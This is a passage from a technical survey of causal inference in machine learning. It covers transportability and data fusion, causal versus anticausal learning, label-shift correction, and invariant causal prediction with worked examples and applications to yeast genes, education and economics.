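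Sources can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Suppose that a drug affects strokes only by changing blood pressure, and that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and strokes. Hidden factors do influence who takes the drug, so observations of the target do not settle its effect. Study A randomized the drug in people whose blood pressure responds as it does in the target, but who have a different risk of stroke at a given pressure. Study B set blood pressure by other means, in people who have the target's risk at each pressure but respond differently to the drug. Then

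P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z|do(x)) P_B(y|do(z))

If 70% of people given the drug in study A have low blood pressure, and the stroke risk in study B is 5% at low pressure and 15% at high pressure, then the stroke risk under treatment in the target population is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08.

By 2016, Bareinboim and Pearl presented transport as one part of "data fusion", the problem of answering a causal question from data sets that differ in population, sampling, and whether anyone intervened. They reported complete solutions for transport from several sources, including sources in which only some variables can be randomized, and wrote that the problem of external validity could be considered "solved". Their solution identifies which effects can be computed when the causal diagrams are given. The same reasoning applies to transporting purely statistical relations from one observational study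 to another, which is how machine learning researchers later used it.

### Objections to assuming the graph

To draw a selection diagram, a researcher must know the causal graph and where the populations may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this is more than an ordinary causal analysis requires. Selection diagrams also represent differences between populations as local changes to separate mechanisms, so Cartwright's carburettor is a problem for them too. If one feature determines several causal connections, a difference in that feature must be represented by several S-nodes, and each additional S-node reduces what can be transported.

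They reply that any principled use of observational data to study causes depends on comparable judgements about what has been left out, and that a diagram at least lets critics examine those judgements. This is a fair defence of writing the assumptions down, but it gives no reason to think a particular diagram is right.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed with the approach itself. In an exchange with Bareinboim that he posted on his blog as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), he preferred partial pooling. This method estimates the effect in each population as a compromise between that population's own data and the average over all populations, weighting the average according to how much the populations seem to vary. He argued that an experiment in one population can always inform an estimate for another if the two have some connection,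 so the yes-or-no question of whether an effect is transportable is no longer important. Bareinboim answered that when the data do not determine an effect, the Bayesian estimate remains spread over a range however large the sample, and its shape depends on the prior assumptions. He asked Gelman to demonstrate partial pooling on the language-skill example, but Gelman said he found live applications more convincing than toy examples.

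Bareinboim's point is strongest when there is one source population and no experiment in the target, because the data then contain no direct evidence of how much the effect varies between populations. With trials from twenty countries, researchers can estimate that variation, and pooling the trials requires much less causal knowledge than drawing a selection diagram.

A commenter named Jared raised a more practical difficulty in the same discussion. Graphical methods make it easy to find the right adjustment once there is a graph, but "the hard part is coming up with that graph". He doubted that anyone could defend a graph of hundreds of variables in epidemiology or the social sciences, and he asked how much the conclusions would change if one arrow were added. Bareinboim replied that someone who doesn't know the structure can connect every variable to every other and so claim nothing about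 the world, though he admitted that such a graph is not very useful for inference. He added that large graphs can be drawn with confidence for family pedigrees, but he did not answer the question about sensitivity. In the income example, a simple formula gives the answer, but adding one hidden common cause makes the answer impossible to obtain.

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton later criticized the special status of randomized trials and called for combining many kinds of evidence, including theory. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed the proposal but said they had overlooked data fusion, which already provides a formal theory for doing this. Data fusion tells researchers how to combine evidence once they have agreed on the diagrams, but the theoretical knowledge that goes into the diagrams has to come from elsewhere.

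Epidemiologists often justify reweighting without a graph by assuming that people with the same values of certain covariates would respond alike in both populations. Some compared this to the assumption that a study has no hidden confounding. Pearl and Bareinboim (2019), in *Note on "Generalizability of Study Results"*, called the parallel "syntactic at best" and warned that a researcher who can judge confounding within one study may be unable to judge differences between two populations.

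Another objection from epidemiology is that selection diagrams do not encode the scale on which researchers measure an effect, as *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, points out. If a drug lowers risk by ten percentage points at every age, the difference in risk can be carried over to another population without adjusting for age, even though the risk itself depends on age. A diagram with an arrow from age to the outcome would still require the adjustment. Pearl and Bareinboim had acknowledged that theirs was a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might modify the effect. The endorsed framework still recommends using selection diagrams and basing them on a systematic review of the literature.

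Some applied researchers do draw the diagrams. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* transported results from two addiction treatment trials to other populations. The team built its diagram from trial protocols, earlier studies, data and its members' own expertise, and its addiction medicine specialists then reviewed it. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets that also control for confounding, without a graph drawn in advance.

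## Causal and anticausal learning, 2012–2013

Selection diagrams require detailed causal knowledge. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, assumed much less. They considered one input X and one label Y with no hidden common cause, and supposed that the learner knows which causes the other. In causal learning, X causes Y, and the learner predicts an effect from its cause. In anticausal learning, Y causes X, and the learner infers a cause from its effect. They argued that the causal direction determines which changes of environment a predictor can handle and which kinds of extra data can improve it.

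Anticausal learning is common, though it may sound unnatural. "On Causal and Anticausal Learning" (2012) gives the example of reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the image. A program that identifies the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect.

### Independence of mechanism and input

Let C be the cause and E the effect, with E := φ(C, N_E), where φ is a function and N_E is noise independent of C. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism P(E|C) contains no information about the distribution P(C), and vice versa, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They consider this plausible when a natural mechanism works the same way whatever its input. In gene splicing, for example, the cell's basic machinery has probably stayed much the same across species,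 although the genetic sequences it processes differ. They note that the assumption is close to exogeneity in economics.

Two members of the team, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, had stated the assumption more exactly in 2010. They used Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The assumption is that, up to a constant,

K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C))

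so that knowing one part does not shorten the description of the other.

The assumption usually fails in the reverse direction, because P(E) and P(C|E) both depend on the cause's distribution and on the mechanism. Suppose that C is uniform between 0 and 1 and E := C². The values of E are concentrated near 0, where the square function is flat, and the share of them below any value e is √e, which is the function that recovers C from E. Somebody who knew that C was uniform and that the mechanism φ was increasing could therefore work out φ from values of E alone, but not from values of C alone, however many they had.

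### What follows in each direction

Schölkopf and colleagues consider, for each causal direction, how data can change or grow. The table gives their main conclusions.

| Situation | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs' distribution changes | Covariate shift: keep the old relation | Find out whether the labels' distribution or the mechanism changed |
| The labels' distribution changes | Find out whether the inputs' distribution or the mechanism changed | Label shift: correct with Bayes' rule |
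| Concept drift: φ changes, the noise does not | Learn the new φ and keep the old noise | The same, then apply Bayes' rule |
| Transfer: the noise changes, φ does not | Fit one φ to both data sets | The same, then apply Bayes' rule |
| Semi-supervised learning: more unlabeled inputs, no shift | No help | May help |

Two of the entries follow directly from the independence assumption. If X causes Y and P(X) changes, the mechanism P(Y|X) should stay the same. If Y causes X and P(Y) changes, P(X|Y) should stay the same, and Bayes' rule gives the new P(Y|X).

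Adapting is harder when only the effect's distribution has visibly changed, since either the cause or the mechanism could be responsible. The team's solutions mostly assume additive noise, E = φ(C) + N_E. Suppose that φ(C) is always −2 or 2 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, so the distribution of E has two humps. If the distribution of the cause has changed, one hump grows and the other shrinks. If the noise has increased, both humps widen. The learner can therefore tell from the shape of the new distribution which factor to update. When Y causes X, this also requires that different distributions of Y always produce different distributions of X. A symptom that is equally common in sick and healthy people doesn't meet this requirement, because its frequency stays the same however many people are sick.

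Under concept drift, the noise distribution is known from the old environment, so labeled data from the new one only have to determine φ. In the transfer case the learner fits a single function to both data sets and requires the leftover errors to be independent of the cause within each. (The paper remarks that Pearl and Bareinboim's notion of transportability, which expresses invariance through conditional independences, is not general enough to include this case.)

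Assuming additive noise can also make it possible to identify the causal direction. Any joint distribution of two variables can be modeled in either direction if the model is unrestricted. If the noise must be additive, a distribution generally fits in at most one direction, although a linear function with Gaussian noise fits in both. The 2012 methods nevertheless assume the direction is known.

The paper recommends modelling P(X|Y) first in anticausal problems, because the backward relation, P(Y|X), can be complicated. If Y is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is Y plus noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the average of X for a given Y is Y. The average of Y for a given x is x in the middle of the range, but (x + 0.1)/2 when x is below 0.1, since Y cannot be negative. This average of Y would also change if P(Y) changed.

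### When unlabeled inputs can help

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones from the same distribution. The unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), which is useful only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X). Methods therefore rely on assumptions that link the two, such as the cluster assumption that inputs in the same cluster have the same label.

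Such a link is natural in an anticausal problem. If two diseases produce different symptoms, the patients form two clusters, and one labeled patient from each may be enough to identify the disease in each cluster. We would not normally expect such a link in a causal problem. Suppose X is the dose of a drug, Y is whether the drug works, and doses cluster at 10 mg and 50 mg because tablets come in those sizes. The clusters do not show whether the drug starts to work at 12 mg or 48 mg. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is pointless in causal problems. Their conclusion depends on the independence assumption, which would fail if the manufacturer had chosen the tablet sizes to lie on either side of the effective dose.

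Calling semi-supervised learning pointless in the causal direction is also slightly too strong. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, note that P(X) can still improve the estimate of the expected loss. When a model is too simple to fit the true relation between inputs and labels everywhere, unlabeled inputs show where it most needs to be accurate, but they give no information about the relation itself.

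### The meta-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on three collections of results that others had published. They classified a data set as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. A data set was causal if some inputs caused the label and none was an effect of it or confounded with it, though in practice they accepted data sets in which the dependence was mainly causal. They put unclear cases in a third category.

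The first collection came from a benchmark chapter in a 2006 book on semi-supervised learning. The chapter compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight data sets with 100 labeled points each. Unlabeled data did not significantly improve accuracy on the single causal data set but helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. The semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers, so differences in accuracy could come from something other than the unlabeled data.

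The second collection, from 2010, allowed a cleaner comparison. It covered six classifiers, with and without self-training, on 26 data sets from a public repository. In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabeled data and then learns from those labels. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error on the three causal data sets, but it did on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.

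The third collection covered regression and came from a 2006 study with 31 distinct data sets. Before the analysis, the team classed seven as anticausal and nine as causal. Unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0156 for these and p = 0.6523 for the nine causal ones.

The results agree with the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also classified the data sets, and their classification was subjective. Only 13 data sets in the three collections were causal, too few to show that unlabeled data have no effect on such problems. The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give for seven data sets, so it shows only that results improved on all seven. The prediction that unlabeled data may help on anticausal problems is also hard to refute, because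 it is consistent with data sets on which they do not help. The team called the analysis preliminary.

### Correcting for label shift

Correcting for label shift requires the new P(Y), which is usually unknown. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Kun Zhang, another member of the 2012 team, and his colleagues distinguished label shift from conditional shift, where P(Y) is fixed and P(X|Y) changes within certain limits, and from generalized target shift, where both change. They relied on background causal knowledge to decide which case applies. For label shift, they chose a weight for each label so that the reweighted training inputs matched the target inputs as closely as possible.

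Matching whole inputs takes so much computation that Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola could not run the method on more than about 8,000 examples. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* they matched the outputs of a classifier instead. A classifier's output depends only on the input, so if P(X|Y) is the same in the source and target, the classifier is right and wrong at the same rates for each label in both.

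Suppose that a classifier detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of people without it, and that it flags 27% of patients in a new hospital. If q is the share of patients there who have the disease, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27

so q = 0.07/0.7 = 0.1. The true rate is 10%, although the classifier flags almost three times as many.

The next step is to correct individual predictions. If half the training patients had the disease but only a tenth of patients do now, sick patients are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common as in training, and healthy ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. A patient to whom the classifier gave a 0.9 probability of disease now has weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for disease and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for health, so the corrected probability is 0.5. This correction requires accurate probabilities from the original classifier. Lipton's team instead retrained the classifier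 with the training examples weighted by ratios like these, which doesn't require accurate probabilities.

With more than two labels, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, one for each label. The system has a unique solution only if the classifier's outputs distinguish the labels, and every label in the target must also occur in training. A poor classifier can work in principle, but it magnifies sampling error. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate of q by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the same error would move it by 10 points. After submitting their paper, the three researchers learned that epidemiologists had published a precursor of the estimator for screening tests in 1966.

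Their experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Their weight estimates improved faster with more data than those of the 2013 method, but on extremely small data sets the corrected classifier did worse than the uncorrected one. They created the label shifts by resampling, so P(X|Y) was constant by design.

The assumption may not hold in a real hospital. If half the patients still had the disease, but a new scanner had lowered the detection rate to 44% and the false alarm rate to 10%, the classifier would also flag 27% of patients, and the correction would make its predictions much worse. Lipton's team proposes checking whether the reweighted training inputs resemble the target's inputs to within sampling error. A larger difference suggests that the assumption is wrong.

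### Later theory and tests

In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) derived how a learner's excess risk, its extra loss compared with the best possible predictor, depends on the amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data. If X causes Y and P(Y|X) is the same in both environments, the excess risk scales as k/m, where k is the number of values X can take and m is the number of labeled examples. The unlabeled data do not reduce it. If P(Y|X) has changed, the excess risk never reaches zero, however much data the learner has.

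If Y causes X, the unlabeled data always matter. Under label shift the excess risk falls in proportion to

1/n + k′/(n + m)

where k′ is the number of labels. Only target data can show the new P(Y), which accounts for the first term, while both data sets help to show how each label produces its inputs. Even if P(Y) and P(X|Y) have both changed, the excess risk goes to zero as n grows.

This last result needs a strong condition, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge: the label's distribution and the mechanism must be identifiable from the target inputs alone. A mixture of two Gaussians meets this condition, except that unlabeled data can't determine which Gaussian corresponds to which disease. A single yes-or-no symptom doesn't meet it, because if 27% of patients cough, the disease could be rare and coughing common among the healthy, or the reverse. The theorems also assume that the cause is independent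 of the mechanism, so they derive consequences of that principle without testing it.

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test, on language tasks. They treated one item as the cause of another if people produced the second in response to the first. English-to-Spanish translation is causal if the sentence was written in English and then translated into Spanish, and anticausal if it was translated from Spanish into English. Question answering is anticausal if annotators wrote the questions about a passage they had been given, but causal if the questions were search queries that someone answered later.

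The team collected published results on 55 causal and 50 anticausal tasks. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by 0.04 points on average in the causal tasks and by 1.70 points in the anticausal ones (p = 0.011). They also predicted that domain adaptation, which here meant adjusting a model with a small labeled sample from the target domain, would work better in causal tasks. The average gains were 5.18 points in 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

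This is a much larger sample than in 2012, and comparing the two groups directly is a better test than testing each separately. Although the average gain in the causal tasks was near zero, the standard deviation was 4.23 points, which means that unlabeled data made a considerable difference to many of them, for better or worse. Jin and colleagues warn that researchers have put more effort into some tasks than others and that their own selection of studies may be biased.

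They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English text by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then corrupted whichever version was to be the effect. Unlabeled data raised the BLEU score, a measure of agreement with a reference text, by 38 points in both anticausal tasks and by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. The method may explain part of this gap, because the unlabeled data trained the model to repair corrupted text, which helps when the input is the corrupted version.

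To test the principle itself, they measured how many bits neural networks needed to compress pairs of original and translated sentences. Compressing the original first and then the translation took fewer bits than the reverse order in five of six data sets, all but French to English. They knew of no way to test the differences for statistical significance.

### Causes and effects together

In many problems, the inputs include both causes and effects of the target. A doctor predicts a disease from risk factors, which may cause it, and from symptoms, which it causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write X_C for the causes and X_E for the effects and ask what unlabeled pairs (X_C, X_E) can contribute to learning. Under the independence assumption, P(X_C) contributes nothing. The useful information is in P(X_E|X_C), the distribution of symptoms among people with given risk factors, because it depends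 on how risk factors lead to disease and how disease leads to symptoms.

The earlier example of the pollutant, the lung disease and the measuring device shows how this works. The device reading X2 is the severity Y plus noise, so a regression of X2 on the exposure X1 has slope 1, the same as the slope of Y on X1. Somebody who knows that the device has no systematic error can therefore find the rule that predicts Y as X1 without measuring severity. Values of X1 alone would be useless for this.

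For classification, they propose a conditional cluster assumption, under which effects depend on causes in a similar way among people with the same label. Suppose a blood marker rises with exposure in sick people and falls with exposure in healthy people, and exposure is measured relative to its average. The data form a cross. An ordinary clustering method may split the cross into left and right halves, each with as many sick people as healthy people, and misclassify about half of them. A method that looks for two lines can separate the groups and needs only a few labels to identify which group is sick. The team reports that tests on synthetic and medical data support the analysis.

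Two later studies continue this work with simulated data. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) considers a learner who updates prior beliefs about both the cause's distribution and the mechanism. If the prior treats them as independent, unlabeled causes don't change the learner's beliefs about the mechanism. If the prior wrongly links them, unlabeled causes slow the learning of the mechanism, and more of them slow it further. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) compares methods on seven causal graphs. A method that learned the causes' and effects' contributions jointly seemed to use unlabeled data best in several graphs. In one graph, a causal method that learned the parts separately may have made predictions worse, and in another an ordinary semi-supervised method beat the causal ones, so an algorithm evidently doesn't always benefit from knowing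 the graph.

### Does an image cause its label?

The predictions in the table depend on the causal direction, and researchers disagree about that direction in image classification, one of the most studied tasks in machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the task as anticausal in their digit example, and Lipton's team agrees, arguing that objects cause sensory observations.

Arjovsky and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2019 paper on invariant risk minimization. People produce labels by looking at images, so a program that predicts those labels imitates a process that runs from the pixels to the label. They therefore regard supervised learning from annotations as causal and expect P(label|pixels) to often be invariant. They use "anticausal" only for methods that try to recover the factors in nature that produced the pixels.

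Under the rule used by Jin and colleagues, whether a task is causal or anticausal depends on how the data set was labeled. They give the example of guessing a writer's intention from a text, which is anticausal if the writers stated their intentions beforehand and causal if other people annotated the texts later. By the same reasoning, recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal if the label records what the writer meant to write, and classifying photographs that annotators labeled afterwards is causal.

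Much of the disagreement is about what the label stands for. A cow causes an image, and the image causes an annotator to write "cow", so predicting the annotation from the image is causal and predicting the animal is anticausal. The two tasks coincide for clear photographs but differ for a blurred one that could show a cow or a horse. If cows become more common, such a photograph is more likely to show a cow, and a classifier meant to identify animals needs the label shift correction. Annotators who judge each photograph by itself will still write "cow" for it as often as before, so a classifier meant to predict their answers does not need the correction.

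Evidence that unlabeled photographs improve classifiers would not settle the dispute. On the causal view, the photographs should be unhelpful only if the annotators' concepts are unrelated to the kinds of images that exist. Jin and colleagues mention that the independence principle can fail when mechanisms have evolved together. The names of animals are a plausible example, since people tend to give separate names to things that look different.

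The causal view also changes the explanation of why a network fails to recognize a cow on a beach. If annotators call it a cow there as readily as on a pasture, P(Y|X) is the same in both places. The network fails because its training photographs included too few beaches for it to learn not to rely on the landscape.

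## Invariant causal prediction, 2015–2018

The methods for causal and anticausal learning require knowing in advance which variables are causes. In a paper released in 2015 and published in 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method for finding the direct causes of a variable Y from data. They started from the theorem described earlier, that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables. With data from several environments, an investigator can therefore reject any candidate set of direct causes if the distribution of Y given that set changes between environments. ICP relies on the claim that causal relations are invariant and does not need the more doubtful converse, that invariant relations are causal.

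### The invariance hypothesis and its test

Suppose that investigators have measured Y and the candidate causes X_1, ..., X_p in several environments. For a set S of candidates, the invariance hypothesis H(S) is that a single linear relation holds in every environment e:

Y_e = μ + Σ_{k in S} γ_k X_{k,e} + ε_e

The intercept μ and the coefficients γ_k must be the same in all environments. The noise ε_e must be independent of the variables in S and have the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the candidate variables may change in any way.

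The procedure first tests H(S) at a chosen significance level α for every set S, including the empty set. Its output Ŝ is the intersection of all sets S for which the test did not reject H(S). If the test rejects H(S) for every S, Ŝ is empty.

Peters and colleagues give two tests. Method I fits a regression to the data from all environments but one, predicts Y in the environment left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. Method II, which is faster but only approximate, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

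The example of exposure X1, disease severity Y and device reading X2 has four possible sets. With enough patients from hospitals A and B, the test gives these results:

| Set | Best linear prediction in A | Best linear prediction in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | Rejected |
| {X2} | 2/3 X2, error 0.67 | 5/9 X2, error 2.22 | Rejected |
| {X1, X2} | 1/2 X1 + 1/2 X2, error 0.5 | 4/5 X1 + 1/5 X2, error 0.8 | Rejected |
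| {X1} | X1, error 1 | X1, error 1 | Accepted |

Only {X1} passes, so the output is {X1}. The investigator has found the cause without a causal graph and without knowing what differed between the hospitals.

### The coverage guarantee

Let S* be the set of true direct causes. H(S*) is true, so a valid test rejects S* with probability at most α. Whenever the test does not reject S*, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its members lacks. Therefore

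P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure may run thousands of tests, but it needs no multiple-testing correction because its guarantee depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the intersection.

The guarantee protects against including false causes but not against missing true ones, so an empty output always satisfies it. Peters and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by taking the union of the intervals computed for each accepted set. This union contains the true coefficient with probability at least 1 − 2α, where one α covers the risk of rejecting S* and the other the risk that the interval for S* misses the coefficient.

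The guarantee still holds if the investigator merges two environments by mistake, because the relation between Y and its causes is the same in the mixture, although the tests have less variation to use. An investigator with a single data set can create environments by dividing it on a variable that is neither Y nor an effect of Y. If we divided the patients into those with high and low device readings, the high group would have more severe disease at any given exposure, and the test would reject the true cause.

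### When the causes can be found

If the environments are identical, the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test, so the method returns no causes. Adding environments can make more causes identifiable in principle, without making any unidentifiable.

The output also depends on how the hospitals differ. Suppose they differ only in the precision of their devices. The test rejects {X2} and {X1, X2} and accepts {X1}. It also accepts the empty set, because the variance of Y is 2 in both hospitals, so the output is empty. If instead the hospitals differ only in exposure, with variance 1 in one and 4 in the other, the test rejects the empty set and {X2}, whose slope changes from 2/3 to 5/6. It accepts {X1} and {X1, X2}, and their intersection is the correct answer, {X1}.

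Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the output contains all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian model without hidden variables or cycles if any one of these conditions holds:

- For every variable except Y, there is an environment in which an intervention sets that variable alone to a value other than its average.
- For every variable except Y, there is an environment in which an intervention changes the variance or the mean of that variable's noise alone.
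- There are two environments, and in the second the noise of every variable except Y is rescaled or shifted by independent random amounts.

The phrase "other than its average" is necessary. Let W and Z be two causes of Y:

W := N_W
Z := −W + N_Z
Y := W + Z + N_Y

The effects of W on Y cancel, so Y equals N_Z + N_Y. Setting W to its average of 0 leaves Y unchanged. Setting Z to 0 gives Y = N_W + N_Y, which has the same distribution as before if N_W and N_Z have the same distribution. The empty set then passes the invariance test across all three environments, so ICP identifies neither W nor Z as a cause of Y.

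These conditions are sufficient but often stricter than necessary. A single intervention is enough to identify all the direct causes of Y if it acts on a direct cause that all the others affect and that affects none of them, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. Intervening on an effect of Y only helps to exclude that effect.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose that the mechanism of Y also changes, so that N_Y has variance 1 in hospital A and 2 in hospital B. The error of the rule X1 is 1 in A and 2 in B, so the test rejects {X1} along with the other three sets. The output is empty, which is uninformative but not false. If investigators believe that only a few environments had such changes, they can accept any set that passes after they leave out that many environments.

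Hidden common causes can lead invariant causal prediction to return an indirect cause instead of a direct one. Suppose that a doctor's advice affects whether patients take a drug, the drug affects recovery, and patients' unmeasured health affects both drug-taking and recovery. If the environments differ only in how often doctors give the advice, the drug alone fails the test, while the advice alone and the two together pass. The method therefore returns only the advice, which affects recovery indirectly, through the drug.

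Peters and colleagues assume faithfulness, which excludes independences that arise from exact cancellation or similar coincidences. They prove that, if the tests are also accurate, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, even when there are hidden variables or the mechanism for Y changes. The worst mistake to expect is therefore reporting an indirect cause as a direct one.

The barometer problem shows what can happen without faithfulness. Suppose the device in both hospitals is almost perfect, so X2 is practically equal to Y, and the mechanism of Y differs between the hospitals as above. The test correctly rejects the empty set and {X1}, but it accepts {X2} and {X1, X2} because Y is almost equal to X2 in both hospitals. ICP therefore outputs {X2}, wrongly identifying the device reading as a cause of the disease. Investigators might well have a measurement this accurate among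 the candidates, so it is sensible to exclude known effects of Y beforehand.

### Gene deletions in yeast

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains, each with a single gene deleted. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other.

The team could test a claim that one gene affects another on the strain that lacked the first gene. To keep that strain out of the analysis, they divided the deletions into three groups and searched for each gene's effects using only the two groups that did not contain its deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since that deletion would be an intervention on the target, Y. A claim counted as correct if the deletion moved the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2%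 of all gene pairs meet this criterion, which does not distinguish direct from indirect effects.

A full search over thousands of genes was impossible, so the team used a standard regression method to select ten candidates for each target and tested only the 176 sets of up to three candidates. They kept results with a single identified cause and discarded a target if no set fitted well, since this suggested that the linear model was wrong.

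ICP predicted eight effects, and six were correct. The team compared this with the eight strongest predictions from each of the other methods. GIES, which searches for the best causal graph using both kinds of data, got two right. IDA, which estimates effects from the ordinary samples alone, also got two right. Ranking pairs by correlation gave one correct prediction with the ordinary samples and two with the pooled data. Random guessing would get two or fewer right 95% of the time.

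This is good evidence that ICP's strongest claims were better than chance and better than its rivals' claims, but eight claims are a small sample. The success rate also depended on the settings. With a looser requirement on fit, Method II made 21 claims, nine of them correct, while one strict version of Method I made only one claim, which was correct. The team had set the tests so that the chance of even one false claim should be about 1%. Two apparent errors in eight therefore suggest that some assumption failed, although the team notes that a deletion may have disturbed other genes or that the criterion may have misclassified a real effect. The search also found very few effects. By the same criterion, roughly 800,000 of the approximately nine million possible pairs count as effects, though many of those are indirect or due to noise.

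In 100 simulated scenarios, ICP's rate of false selections stayed at or below the nominal 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, and LiNGAM, a method that uses departures from Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

### College degrees

The second application had no experiment to check against. The data covered 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools, with 13 attributes such as test scores, family income and parents' education. The target was whether a pupil later earned at least a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college.

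The invariance test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes and rejected the empty set. The 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for only two attributes. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

Both findings are plausible, but they depend on the assumption that distance to a college affects a pupil's chance of a degree only through the recorded attributes. Living near a college could also help directly by reducing the cost of attending, in which case a sufficiently powerful test would reject all sets. The test accepted almost a fifth of them, but this is weak reassurance because it may have lacked the power to reject them.

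### Nonlinear relations

If Y depends nonlinearly on its causes, a linear test may reject the true causes, and the guarantee no longer applies. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, replaced the linear hypothesis with conditional independence. They treated the environment as a variable E and tested whether Y is independent of E given the variables in S. E may be continuous, such as time, but it must not be a direct cause or an effect of Y.

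The hard part is then testing conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no such test can be both valid in general and useful, so every practical test must assume the relations are simple in some way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches in simulations. The most consistent one fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment.

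They applied the method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with nine candidate causes, including child mortality, education spending and GDP per capita, and six continents as environments. Three sets of variables passed the test. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality together with economic and other variables. The three sets have no variable in common, so the output was empty. The two mortality rates are so highly correlated that a set can pass with either one, so neither appears in all three sets.

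Heinze-Deml and colleagues introduced defining sets to recover some information in such cases. A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted set, and no smaller part of it does. With probability at least 1 − α, at least one of its members is a direct cause. The two mortality rates form a defining set here, so the analysis suggests that at least one of them affects fertility but doesn't show which. This conclusion assumes that the continent influences fertility only through the nine candidates, which the researchers admit is debatable.

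They then left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility would change in its countries between 1973 and 2008. ICP's 80% prediction intervals contained the true change in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for a random forest trained on all nine variables and 68% for a baseline that used the average change on the other continents. ICP's advantage comes partly from its wider intervals, which combine the uncertainty of every accepted model. At the 95% level, the baseline's intervals reached their target coverage of 95%.

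### Data without known environments

In many time series, conditions change at unrecorded times. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) showed that ICP does not require known environments if the observations are in order. Estimating when the changes occurred and then running ordinary ICP can invalidate ICP's guarantee, so the method tests each set of predictors against many possible divisions of the data at once.

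For each set S, the method fits one linear regression to the whole series and divides the errors by their overall size. If H(S) is true and the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of these scaled errors does not depend on the unknown coefficients or the noise variance. It can therefore be simulated to find how large a difference between two stretches of time could arise by chance.

The comparison must cover slopes as well as errors. If Y rises by 1 for each unit of X in the first half of a series and falls by 1 in the second half, the pooled slope is about 0 and the errors look the same in both halves. Regressing the errors on X separately in each half reveals the change. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, Pfister and colleagues' method lost little power by not knowing the true dates of the changes, and it did better than the original ICP because it used a better test.

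Pfister and colleagues applied the method to the monthly exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017, with nine candidate causes. When they allowed for four months of past values, three of their five tests identified two causes at the 5% level: the share of foreign currency investments among the Swiss National Bank's assets, and Swiss GDP. They find this economically plausible, since the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc. However, they measured Swiss GDP in euros, using each month's average exchange rate, so the exchange rate partly determines this variable, which makes it a questionable cause.

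### Costs

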